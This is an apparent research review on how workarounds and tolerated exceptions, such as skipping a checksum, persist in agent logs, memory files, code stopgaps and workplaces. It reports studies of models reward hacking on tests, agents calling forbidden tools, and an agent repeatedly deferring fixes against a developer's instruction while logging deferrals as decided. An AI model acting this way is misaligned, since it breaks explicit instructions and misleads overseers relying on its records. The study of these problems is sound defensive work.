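Removing the cheating traces worked best. The apparent conflict with the deletion experiment may reflect differences in the models used. o4-mini cheated only occasionally and is not known to share a base model with the student, while Dang and colleagues used a teacher that strongly favored deletion and a student built from the same model. Filtering may be enough when the workaround is rare in the logs, but less reliable when it is already normal practice. Khalifa and colleagues could also check every trace against the right answer, whereas a company would need to know which restores had required a checksum.

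When a run passes the test by cheating, the penalty lowers its reward from 1 to 1 − p, where p is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest failure gets 0, so even under the largest penalty, passing by cheating gets a higher reward than failing honestly. The penalty still reduced cheating, including on HumanEval, where the rate fell from 38% to 15%.

In these puzzles a program could detect every cheat by comparing files, but real monitors miss some. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties and filtering reduced the cheating a monitor could detect but left high rates of cheating it could not detect. The paper proposes instead letting the model learn the unwanted behavior in an added set of weights, then removing those weights before the model is used. This nearly eliminated cheating in the environments tested.

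Developers can also change the instructions that the model sees during training. In the puzzles, a prompt that called the behavior unwanted badly damaged performance. Inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead tells the model during training to exploit the loophole. The developer removes that instruction when the model goes into use. The model is supposed to learn to cheat only when told to.

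A developer could treat tolerated exceptions similarly by keeping the operator's permission in the training example, so that the model learns to skip the checksum only when someone with authority allows it. Nobody seems to have tested this on recorded exceptions. The goblins are a reason to doubt it would work, since OpenAI rewarded them under one prompt and they appeared under others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training method meant to limit such spread. On coding tasks, the method suppressed reward hacking under every prompt tested and kept the gains in accuracy.

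Adding safety training afterward has helped less. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models a short round of it, the share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, because inspecting the data is not enough. Their students often destroyed something when the prompt left the choice open, but when it explicitly forbade destruction, they did so in at most 3% of trials in nearly every case. A new model could therefore pass a test in which the runbook requires a checksum and still skip the check at a company whose runbook doesn't mention one.

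## Field studies of written procedure and actual work, and what complete logs add

Runbooks have gaps partly because nobody can foresee every situation where they will be needed. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), the safety researcher Hollnagel uses "work-as-imagined" for people's assumptions about how work should be done and "work-as-done" for how people actually do it. He cites Dekker's 2006 account of the terms' role in early debates about resilience engineering, the study of how organizations cope with changing conditions. He traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s.

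People who write a procedure have to imagine the conditions of the work as well as the steps. Whoever wrote "verify the checksum before every restore" assumed that the checksum service would be running. Hollnagel distinguishes planning your own work from planning other people's. People who plan their own day soon notice when it goes differently, and adjust. People who write a procedure for others to follow, at another time and place, get little feedback and often rely on outdated information. Both a runbook's author and an agent that writes a note for later sessions are in this second position.

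Hollnagel recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. He would not force the work to match the procedure or rewrite the procedure to match the work, because working conditions keep changing. He also complains that organizations almost never study how people did a job unless it ended in an accident. An organization with that habit would not examine a successful restore done without a checksum.

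### Photocopier technicians

In the 1980s, Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in California, studied the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. *Talking About Machines* (Orr, 1996) presents their work as continuous, skilled improvisation. It included tasks that were vital to doing the job well but missing from its official definition. Orr saw the job as maintaining a relationship among technician, customer and machine, according to a review, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), and a repair manual covers only part of that work.

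Books In Progress reports that the technicians solved their most baffling faults by discussing them, and learned most from "war stories" about earlier repairs. They told these stories when they had plenty of facts about a machine but no explanation that fit. Like an agent's note, a war story is an account of past conduct. But it keeps the circumstances together with the lesson, and the listener can ask whether the machine in the story was like the one being repaired.

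Lucy Suchman, also at Xerox, studied the people who used the machines, according to Orange Pill Wiki's *Julian Orr's Xerox Technician Studies*. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she argued that people draw on plans as they act, but that a plan can't settle in advance what they will do at each step. If she is right, departing from a runbook is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

Orr set out to describe the work solely from the workers' point of view, so his study is good evidence that improvisation kept the machines running but weaker evidence of how often it caused trouble.

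### Workarounds on hospital wards

The downsides are easier to see in hospitals, many of which require nurses to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Its definition of a workaround also specifies that the practice is informal and temporary.

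Nurses often have a good reason for a workaround. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists problems such as medicines and wristbands without a working barcode, too few devices and poor network connections. A nurse who gives a dose without scanning a damaged wristband treats the patient on time, but if nobody reports the wristband, the next nurse will have the same problem. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Bridging the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done* (2017) argues that efforts to improve care will fail if they ignore how staff actually work, which often means getting past an obstacle without reporting or removing it. In one study covered by the review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

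Agents could hide a fault in the same way. If they restore the database without a checksum whenever the service is down, the outages stop causing visible trouble, and the company loses its main reason to repair the service.

The review found 46 studies with examples of workarounds, but the reviewers could not always recognize a workaround from the nurse's actions alone and sometimes needed to know the reason. For instance, they counted skipping the check of a patient's identity band as a workaround when the obstacle was the time the check took. A complete record of every scan would not have included that reason.

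### Comparing a log with a procedure

An anthropologist has to follow technicians around to see what they do, whereas software can log every command an agent runs. Process mining methods use such event logs to reconstruct how work is done. Each logged event includes at least an activity and the case it belongs to, such as one particular restore. Analysts can draw a model of the process from the log or compare the log with an existing model, which is called conformance checking.

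Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, do this by replaying the log on a diagram of the procedure, using tokens to keep track of progress. In a simple sequence, each step takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. If the log contains a step that has no token waiting, the software adds one and counts it as missing. Any token still on the diagram at the end counts as remaining. The fitness of the run is

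f = 0.5(1 − m/c) + 0.5(1 − r/p)

where m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number remaining and p the number produced. For a whole log, each of these is a total over all runs.

Suppose the restore procedure has ten steps in a fixed order, and an agent skips the checksum. The replay produces ten tokens, one to start the run and one for each of the nine completed steps. It also consumes ten, one for each completed step and one to close the run. The step after the checksum has no token to consume, so m = 1. The token for the checksum is left over, so r = 1. The score is 0.5(1 − 1/10) + 0.5(1 − 1/10) = 0.9.

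An agent that skipped a courtesy email would also score 0.9, so the score doesn't show whether the missing step was a formality or the only safeguard. The length of a gap also has little effect. Skipping five steps in a row would score 0.83, higher than the 0.78 for skipping two separate steps, because an unbroken gap adds only one missing and one remaining token. Rozinat and van der Aalst accept this because a gap could always mean that the diagram lacks a link. For the company's log of 40 restores, 31 of them without a checksum, fitness would be about 0.92.

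Rozinat and van der Aalst use an invented set of 1,459 insurance claims as their example. The procedure requires an expert's opinion on every high-value claim, and staff skipped it in 51 cases. The log still scores about 0.995 for fit with the procedure. But only 252 of the claims were high-value, so about a fifth of the claims that needed an expert's opinion didn't get one. Rozinat and van der Aalst remark that, at first glance, the model of the procedure seems to lack a way to skip the consultation. When they add one, the same log fits perfectly. They leave the final interpretation to someone who knows the business, because either the work or the model could be at fault. Without that person's judgment, a company could clear every violation from the results by changing the procedure to allow it.

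Besides the score, analysts can use the position of a missing token to identify the skipped step, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) reports that token replay was once the standard method, but analysts largely abandoned it for more advanced ones. The newer methods are slower on large logs and, like token replay, don't show which steps matter.

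### Process mining on agents' traces

Two coding agents can fix the same bug with almost identical code, as *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) illustrates, so finding out how they worked requires examining their traces. Since 2025, researchers have begun using process mining for this.

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a toy calculator 290 times on the same sum. Its instructions told a manager agent to delegate the arithmetic and never to use the calculation tools itself. In most runs it used them anyway. The researchers then gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, and it still called some tools. It stopped only after they also tightened the wording of the instructions. The published setup gave the manager no earlier runs to copy, so it broke its instructions without any precedent, as some agents in Unfinished-Bench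 did.

They also calculated how many runs an analyst needs to catch a rare departure. The arithmetic is the same as for rare warnings in a sample of traces. To have a 95% chance of seeing a departure, an analyst needs 299 runs if it occurs in 1% of runs and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%.

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) had 18 practitioners at the software company SAP interact with four agents that ran a simulated coffee shop, which produced 371 cases. Conformance checking showed that the order agent had skipped calculating the total. In one set of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in four, and the agents completed the order either way. The researchers had induced some of the failures, so the log can't show how common such omissions are in real use. Most of the practitioners said the analysis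 made the agents' behavior more transparent, but the study didn't test whether it improved decisions.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, offer a way around the problem of equal weights. An analyst writes rules about the order and content of an agent's actions and gives each rule a weight. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all the rules)

If the checksum rule has a weight of 11 and nine other rules have a weight of 1 each, an agent that skips only the checksum scores 0.45. Setting those weights still requires someone to know that the checksum matters most.

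All seven models tested did worst at keeping steps in the right overall order. The same rules can also be used to stop an action before it happens. In one setting, the software blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it, which improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst for four models because their agents lost the chance to recover. But the test tasks used arithmetic tools with names like "tool_a", so the agents never faced a situation that might have justified an exception, such as an outage or an impatient operator.

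### Reasons and permissions

These methods can find a skipped step, but the log may not contain the information needed to decide whether the agent should have skipped it. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that when a model provides no summary of its reasoning, analysts can tell that an agent deviated but not why. Cao and colleagues point out that ordinary traces record which tools an agent called and with what inputs, but not whether its actions followed policy.

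Permission can be even harder to recover than the reason. Rozinat and van der Aalst note that some steps, such as a telephone call, may never enter the log, so if the operator approved the restore by phone, the log has no record of it. Before the analysis, they also remove any event that doesn't match a step in the model. This could delete an approval given in a logged chat, because the runbook has no step for granting exceptions.

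A company could solve part of this problem by logging each approval as a separate event, with the same provenance and expiry fields as a stored record. The rule could then require either a checksum or a current approval before any restore.

Even a log with good records of permission is of little use if people don't read it. One long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens of trace, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). *AgentTrails* (2026) calls comparing traces as text tedious. Process mining condenses the traces, but someone has to run the analysis and act on it. In many companies, the only regular readers of the log may be later agents, which read it to find out what to do.

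### When the log becomes the procedure

Rozinat and van der Aalst distinguish descriptive models, which capture how people work, from prescriptive models, which set out how people should work. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms. A model drawn from a log is descriptive, but once agents follow it, it becomes prescriptive in practice, even if nobody has approved the change.

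Some researchers want to make this step routine. *TraceCompiler* (2026) turns agents' traces into mostly deterministic workflows, which largely repeat the same steps each time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, propose that process mining should turn records of past work into accountable action as well as hindsight. This could save much repeated effort, but the resulting workflows depend on which traces are used. *AgentLens* (2026) observes that several collections of coding-agent traces filter or organize them mainly by outcome. A workflow built from the company's successful restores might well leave out the checksum, since most of those restores skipped it.

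Xerox's manual did not change when a technician improvised a repair, so managers could still compare it with the work, however outdated it was. If a company draws a new procedure from its agents' log and then checks the same log against it, fitness will be close to 1, however many checksums the agents skipped. The check is informative only if the procedure comes from another source, such as a runbook that nobody can change without a named person's approval. The 31 restores would still count as violations of that runbook, and someone could ask why there were so many.

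## Software records of temporary fixes that became permanent

Explaining why there were so many requires knowing when the exception began and whether anyone tried to end it. Restore logs seldom record this, but a program's version history often does. Version control systems such as Git save every set of changes to the code, called a commit, with its author, date and a short message, so researchers can find the day a temporary fix was added and the day it was removed.

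Readers of the code first have to recognize a fix as temporary, and programmers often help by labelling it in a comment, which is text in the code that the computer ignores. Tomcat, a widely used web server, once contained the comment "TODO this needs to move to RealmBase...this is just a quick hack". Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in the code causes later. Researchers call it self-admitted when a developer comments that the code is a stopgap, unfinished or wrong.

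Potdar and Shihab, who began this line of research, found comments marking temporary fixes in up to 31% of the files in four large projects, according to *FIXME* (2022), a later study of comments about database code. More experienced developers tended to write most of these comments, and time pressure made no measurable difference.

To measure how long stopgaps last, researchers search each version of a program for comments that describe a fix as temporary, using a list of typical phrases or a trained classifier. A comment's lifetime runs from the commit that added it to the commit that removed it, measured in days or commits. Comments still present at the end of the study have no known lifetime, so averages that include only removed comments understate how long stopgaps last.

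### Two accounts of how long stopgaps last

Bavota and Russo (2016) studied 159 open-source projects and found an average of 51 such comments in each. Developers had removed 57% of the comments. *Wait For It* (2019) summarizes the results as showing that the number of comments grew over time and that a stopgap lasted more than 1,000 commits on average before anyone fixed it.

A year later, Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, reported more encouraging results from five projects. Developers removed most of the comments admitting technical debt, and the person who had added a comment was usually the one who removed it. The median lifetime was between 18 and 172 days, depending on the project.

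The two studies' results are closer than they seem. In a cleaned version of the data from the five projects, developers had removed 2,243 of 3,727 comments, or 60%, which is close to Bavota and Russo's 57%. The studies differ mainly in how they measured time. A project with 20 commits a day reaches 1,000 commits in 50 days, while a project with one a day takes almost three years. Maldonado and colleagues also chose very active projects, where code changes quickly.

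The other difference is between an average and a median. *FIXME* gives a second set of lifetimes from the five projects, 82 to 613 days, and calls these the medians and the shorter ones the averages. It seems to have swapped the labels, because Maldonado and colleagues themselves call the shorter ones medians. If so, the averages are several times the medians, which happens when most stopgaps disappear quickly and a few stay for years.

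Suppose a team adds 100 stopgaps a month, of which 90 last one month and ten last five years. The median lifetime is one month, but the average is 6.9 months. After five years, the number of stopgaps in the code levels off at 90 short-lived and 600 long-lived ones. Long-lived stopgaps then make up 87% of those in the code, although they were only 10% of those the team added. Removed stopgaps remain in the version history, but few people look there. An agent that opens the repository would see mostly long-lived stopgaps, and could easily conclude that the team leaves stopgaps in place.

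*Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) found a similar pattern in problems that software tools detected, whether or not a developer had admitted them. In 31 Apache projects and two large industrial systems, a problem had a 23.2% chance of lasting 100 days, but problems that outlasted the median lifespan tended to stay for a long time.

### What happened to the code

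In both accounts, a stopgap counts as removed when its comment disappears, even if the code is still there. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the five projects to see what had happened to the code. They followed 1,691 comments attached to methods. A method is a named block of code that does one job, and a class is a larger unit that contains methods. The table adds up their counts for the five projects.

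| What developers did when the comment disappeared | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Changed the method | 779 | 46% |
| Left the method as it was | 176 | 10% |

So fewer than half of the removals could have been the kind of repair the comment asked for, and some of the changes to methods may have had another purpose. Zampetti and colleagues regard most deletions of a class or method as accidental removals, in which the temporary fix was deleted along with the code around it. A few were deliberate. In Camel, for example, a developer replaced some lookup methods, as a comment had suggested.

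The last row matters most for precedents because it covers cases where developers removed the label but kept the code. Sometimes this was the right decision. In Gerrit, a code review tool, a developer reconsidered a temporary way of sorting a list and deleted the comment asking for a better one, explaining that the existing order was reasonable after all. In other cases the developer had already solved the problem elsewhere, or had perhaps just decided to accept it.

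Later readers usually can't tell whether someone reviewed and accepted a stopgap or everybody forgot it. Commit messages mentioned the stopgap in only about 8% of all removals. Without that mention, both cases look like ordinary code.

### Knight Capital

Studies of comments also miss unlabelled stopgaps. A suppressed warning, an exception in a configuration file or an old feature flag (a setting that turns part of a program on or off) can stay for years without a comment. One such flag contributed to the loss of more than $460 million at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

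Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If Power Peg had run after that, it would never have stopped, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

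In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to begin. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, so the old code stayed on that server, where the flag still started Power Peg.

On the morning of August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares.

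Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse. The earlier version still contained Power Peg, so the flag started it on those servers too. A company that restores an old copy of an agent's memory takes a similar risk, since the copy may contain exceptions that someone has since deleted.

Deleting Power Peg at any time in the nine years after 2003 would probably have prevented the loss, because the flag on the missed server would have had no old code to start. The SEC also names three later chances to prevent it: testing Power Peg after the 2005 change, double-checking the installation, and including the emails in Knight's monitoring. Knight did intend to delete the old code but failed to do so on one of eight servers.

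The order describes an earlier incident that is closer to the checksum case. One weekend in October 2011, Knight used test data in a disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had meant to use the test data only for the weekend, and switching back to live data before the market opened would have prevented the loss. Knight then made changes specific to that system, including adding an item to its disaster recovery checklist. According to the order, it did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, and it had no way to test whether its systems were using outdated data.

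Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC (2013) press release. We know these details because Knight lost a great deal of money and a regulator investigated. Regulators don't publish orders about unused code that never runs, so although the case shows how leftover code can cause harm, we can't use it to estimate how often that happens. Power Peg was a retired function rather than a workaround, so its history is evidence about failure to remove old code, not about people coming to accept a broken rule.

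### Why stopgaps stay

Like the nurses' workarounds, a stopgap that works hides the problem that would have prompted a proper repair. In a survey by Maldonado and colleagues, developers said they mostly removed stopgaps while fixing bugs or adding features, which suggests they had returned to the code for another reason. Zampetti and colleagues could link fewer than 5% of the commits that removed stopgaps to bug fixes, but they could count only fixes identified in the commit message. Either way, a stopgap in working code that nobody needs to change could stay indefinitely.

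Another plausible reason is that the author moves on without leaving an explanation. The evidence is mixed. Maldonado and colleagues found that the original author made most of the removals they studied, as one would expect if other people don't know about the stopgap or don't feel responsible for it. But *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (2021) found that problems lasted about equally long whether their own author or someone else fixed them. That comparison covers only problems that somebody fixed, so it leaves out the cases that matter here, where the author left and nobody ever took over the problem.

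Other parts of a system can also come to depend on the stopgap. In 2005, for example, Knight took a piece of Power Peg for use elsewhere and broke what remained. In the checksum case, the company might notice that restores now take ten minutes and promise its customers that recovery time. Bringing back the checksum would then break that promise, although the original exception had nothing to do with customers.

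Many stopgaps have no owner and no date for their removal. Labelling them in code comments may help a little. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) found that comments admitting a design problem disappeared at 1.56 times the rate of ordinary comments, and those admitting a defect at 1.36 times. This comparison favors the labelled comments, though, because most ordinary comments give nobody a reason to remove them. Developers were slow to deal with missing documentation, probably because they gave it low priority.

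*Wait For It* is about a more useful kind of label, the "on-hold" comment, in which the developer names what they are waiting for, such as a fix in another program. An example would be "skip the checksum until the service is back". Unlike "skip the checksum when the service is slow", it gives a condition that a person or program can check. On-hold comments also suit cases where nobody can predict the right expiry date.

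### Stopgaps in code written with AI

Developers now leave comments admitting technical debt on code that AI systems wrote. In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript code and collected 6,540 different comments that mentioned AI tools. They filtered these for four common labels (TODO, FIXME, HACK and XXX) and, after checking by hand, found 81 that admitted technical debt. That is about 1.2%, but the filter missed any stopgap that a developer described without one of these labels.

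In 17 of the 81 comments (21%), the developer had put off testing. The figure was about 2% in an earlier study of ordinary code, though 81 comments are too few for a precise comparison. Some developers had accepted code they did not understand. One wrote of a function from GitHub Copilot, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). There may never have been anyone who knew why such code was there, whereas the developer who writes an ordinary stopgap knows this at first.

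Surveys are more reassuring. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. Both findings can be true, because even a small share of unverified code is a lot of code, but people may also overstate how careful they are.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how long problems last. The researchers collected about 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants from 6,299 projects. They ran automatic checks on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as introduced by the AI only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the same problem was still in the project's latest version.

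Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, depending on the assistant. The commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, and 89.3% of these were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version.

The 22.7% may not all be permanent, because some of the problems were probably only weeks old when the study ended and developers may have fixed them since. Other problems may have disappeared only because someone deleted the file, as with many of the comments in the older projects. Most of these problems also weren't stopgaps in the sense used here, because nobody had decided to accept them temporarily. In one case, Copilot replaced a number in a test program for Intel cameras with a named constant that it never defined. The program failed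 with an error, and a maintainer still took three weeks to repair it. A skipped check produces no error, so it could last much longer.

Agents also find stopgaps that people then choose to keep. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how developers respond when an agent reviews their code. Some agreed that a suggestion was valid or useful but put it off without setting a date. When an agent pointed out a display problem, one developer replied that it was "fine for now" and referred to a TODO. This reply is a written record of a tolerated exception, and a later agent could read it long after the period the developer had in mind.

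### Whether agents copy the stopgaps they find

Recent studies suggest that agents often write new code where they could have reused code already in the repository. Old stopgaps would multiply if agents instead imitated existing code as closely as they imitate stored traces. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents often ignore existing code and add duplicates that do the same job in a different way, while human reviewers respond neutrally or even positively. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through several rounds of work on the same project and found that they read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first round but only 35.4% in the fifth.

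An agent can't copy a stopgap it never reads, so this is some evidence against simple copying. But both studies concern the reuse of useful code, and neither tests whether an agent that reads a stopgap adopts it. Duplicates can also make a stopgap harder to remove. If an agent has written a second restore function that also lacks a checksum, an engineer who fixes the original may miss the duplicate.

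Agents may also pick up a practice without copying any code. *Lore* (2026) argues that coding agents try to infer a program's purpose and constraints from its existing code, and that the commit messages they write summarize a change without recording the reason for it. People were hardly better at recording reasons in the five older projects. Later work tends to build on what agents write. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) found that developers commonly added new features to AI-assisted code, though they also fixed many bugs.

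A direct test would give agents the same programming task in three copies of a repository: one with a stopgap labelled as temporary, one with the same stopgap unlabelled, and one with a proper solution. The unlabelled copy would represent the 176 methods in the older projects where developers deleted the comment but left the code unchanged. An agent reading one of those methods cannot tell from the code that the developer once meant to replace it.

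## Reports on shared instructions, skills and notes in use

Developers can tell agents to treat some old code as temporary in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the instruction files at the top of a code repository. An exception written into one of these files could reach every agent that works in the repository. Open-source projects publish these files with their full edit history, so they are the easiest kind of shared agent memory to study in real use.

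Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of the two instruction files in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. Of the projects with instructions, 81.8% had changed them since creation. An AI tool's signature appeared on 24.5% of the commits that touched the files, so agents already help write the rules that later agents read.

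About 74% of the directives gave no reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. These two figures are less certain than the counts of files and edits, because language models classified the text and Zarzycki checked only 60 statements by hand.

### Why old lines stay

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its history, and outside mass rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in commits that cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through such a rewrite and found that they grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after.

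If people removed instructions because they had gone out of date, older ones should be more likely to go. Chakrabarti found the opposite, and argues that people can safely delete an instruction only if they know why someone added it. The chance that someone deletes an instruction of age a, measured in commits, is roughly

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a), with ρ(a) = e^(−ba)

where ρ is the chance that the original reason is still recoverable and s is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. Chakrabarti estimates b at 0.222, so ρ halves about every three commits. It falls so fast that many instructions outlast the period when anyone would dare to delete them. On these estimates, 74.5% would stay forever unless a mass rewrite removed them.

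A line about skipping the checksum would therefore be most likely to be deleted within the first few commits after it was added, while somebody still remembered the outage. Anyone who found it later would have to wonder whether restores would fail without it.

This is a single-author preprint, and edit histories can't show what maintainers remember. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the explanation, but they may also feel freer to delete their own work. The two studies also differ on how often people record a reason. Chakrabarti found a reason in 0.9% of instructions, while Zarzycki's figures imply that about a quarter of directives have one. The studies probably set different standards for what counts as a reason.

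Chakrabarti's experiment is better evidence that recording reasons helps. AI agents maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds, trying to infer hidden requirements from failures. Some could attach comments for later maintainers explaining why they had added each instruction. Their instructions ended up 1.4% larger than a reference set, compared with 211.3% for agents without comments, and both groups met 44.0% of the requirements. Chakrabarti still advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. That seems wise, since an agent trying to shorten a file might delete the checksum rule and keep the exception.

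Instructions do not inevitably grow, though. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines the instructions that companies build into their coding agents and reports that the companies removed almost as many segments between versions (2,751) as they added (3,108).

### Whether the files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories, with and without the developers' own instruction files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files the agents generated for themselves made no significant difference either. Both kinds raised costs, the generated files by more than 20% on average.

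However, agents followed the instructions well and did more testing and exploration as a result. An instruction can therefore change what an agent does without improving the outcome.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions earlier work that found efficiency gains, while *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the study by Gloaguen and colleagues among null or conflicting results.

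### Written rules against existing code

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when existing code and new instructions disagree. They built a small web application and gave four agents six choices between two workable options, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently used the other option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

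This is the closest test so far of whether agents copy the stopgaps they find. But the task told them to follow the code's conventions, and neither option was risky. Agents adopted the option in 96% of trials when three examples were in files for the same part of the program, but in only 4% when the three were in files for a parallel part.

The experimenters then made all the existing code contradict the option they wanted. Without further guidance, the agents never produced working code with that option in 60 trials. They did so in 38 trials when the task included a code example of the option, and in 59 when they had a written rule that took priority over existing code. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

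Agents can thus follow one line over the contrary practice of a whole codebase, whether the line restores the checksum or waives it. Agents in Unfinished-Bench broke written rules far more often, but those rules got in the way of finishing the task, while the rule here did not.

### Skills that go out of date

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, describe SkillGuard, a tool from May 2026 that looks for skills that no longer match the systems they depend on. SkillGuard first searches a skill for web addresses, version numbers, settings and similar details. A language model then turns these, and any assumptions stated only in prose, into records of the form

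c = (t, r, v, e)

where t is the type of assumption, v is its value and e is the passage it came from. The role r is either operational, if the skill needs the value in order to work, or incidental. SkillGuard tests only the operational ones, for instance by looking up a package in a public registry or requesting a web address. It ignores a version number in a comment but checks the same number in an installation command.

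Fan and colleagues tried this on 49 real skills, after first deciding for themselves which were out of date.

| | Out of date | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by SkillGuard | 12 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 25 |

Twenty-two of the skills, nearly half, had at least one outdated assumption, and SkillGuard missed ten of them. On review, Fan and colleagues decided that its two apparent false alarms were also real faults, but they kept the original figures. One was a documentation page that had moved, which they say may be harmless. The study is good evidence that real skills become outdated, but it didn't measure how often agents failed as a result.

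A skill that restores the database without a checksum has a different fault, because it was a bad general rule from the day the agent wrote it. Every command and address in it may still work, in which case SkillGuard would find nothing to report. (Repeated edits can also spoil a sound skill, as in the experiments with SKILL-KD.)

Automatic repair could keep the bad practice going. Suppose a new version of the backup program renames the option for skipping the checksum. The old skill would stop working, and an engineer might ask why it used that option. A successful automatic repair would put in the new name, leaving no failure to prompt that question. In tests, a model told which assumption had failed repaired 25 of 32 skills, while one told only that the skill was stale repaired 2 of 20.

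A tool like SkillGuard could catch an exception that names a testable condition, as an on-hold comment does, but it can't use a public registry to check whether an operator's permission still holds.

### Two developers' accounts

In an article published by O'Reilly, a developer describes working with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, on an open-source project. He had told it to put every outstanding fix into the current release, but it kept proposing to postpone some. Once, it asked whether to postpone two fixes and, in the same response, recorded both as "deferred to v1.5.8". A later agent reading that entry could easily mistake it for the developer's decision.

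A separate worker agent with its own memory also proposed deferrals, once while noting that the rule excluded them. This suggests that the habit came from the model rather than the record, but the first agent sent the worker its instructions and may have passed on the idea. The developer counted more than a dozen deferral attempts in about six weeks, but he relied on Cowork itself to find them in the chat history.

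Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, reports the opposite problem with Claude, which recorded lessons but didn't act on them. His CLAUDE.md had grown to more than 500 lines, many of them added after a failure, and he says Claude's separate memory system had prevented no mistakes. However, he would rarely notice when a note had prevented a mistake. In one of his main examples, Claude merged a change without waiting for tests, as it had done before, but it had never saved a lesson from the first occasion, so the example can't show that Claude ignores the warnings it has.

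Meiklejohn describes a recurring bug that may not be a case of precedent. One evening he and Claude fixed a fault in how a program read dates. The next day, Claude wrote a similar feature with the same fault and removed the fix from the original. Meiklejohn calls this copying a broken pattern, but the code already contained the fix, so an agent that copied it faithfully would have kept the fix. Claude may have gone back to its usual way of writing such code, or worked from an older copy.

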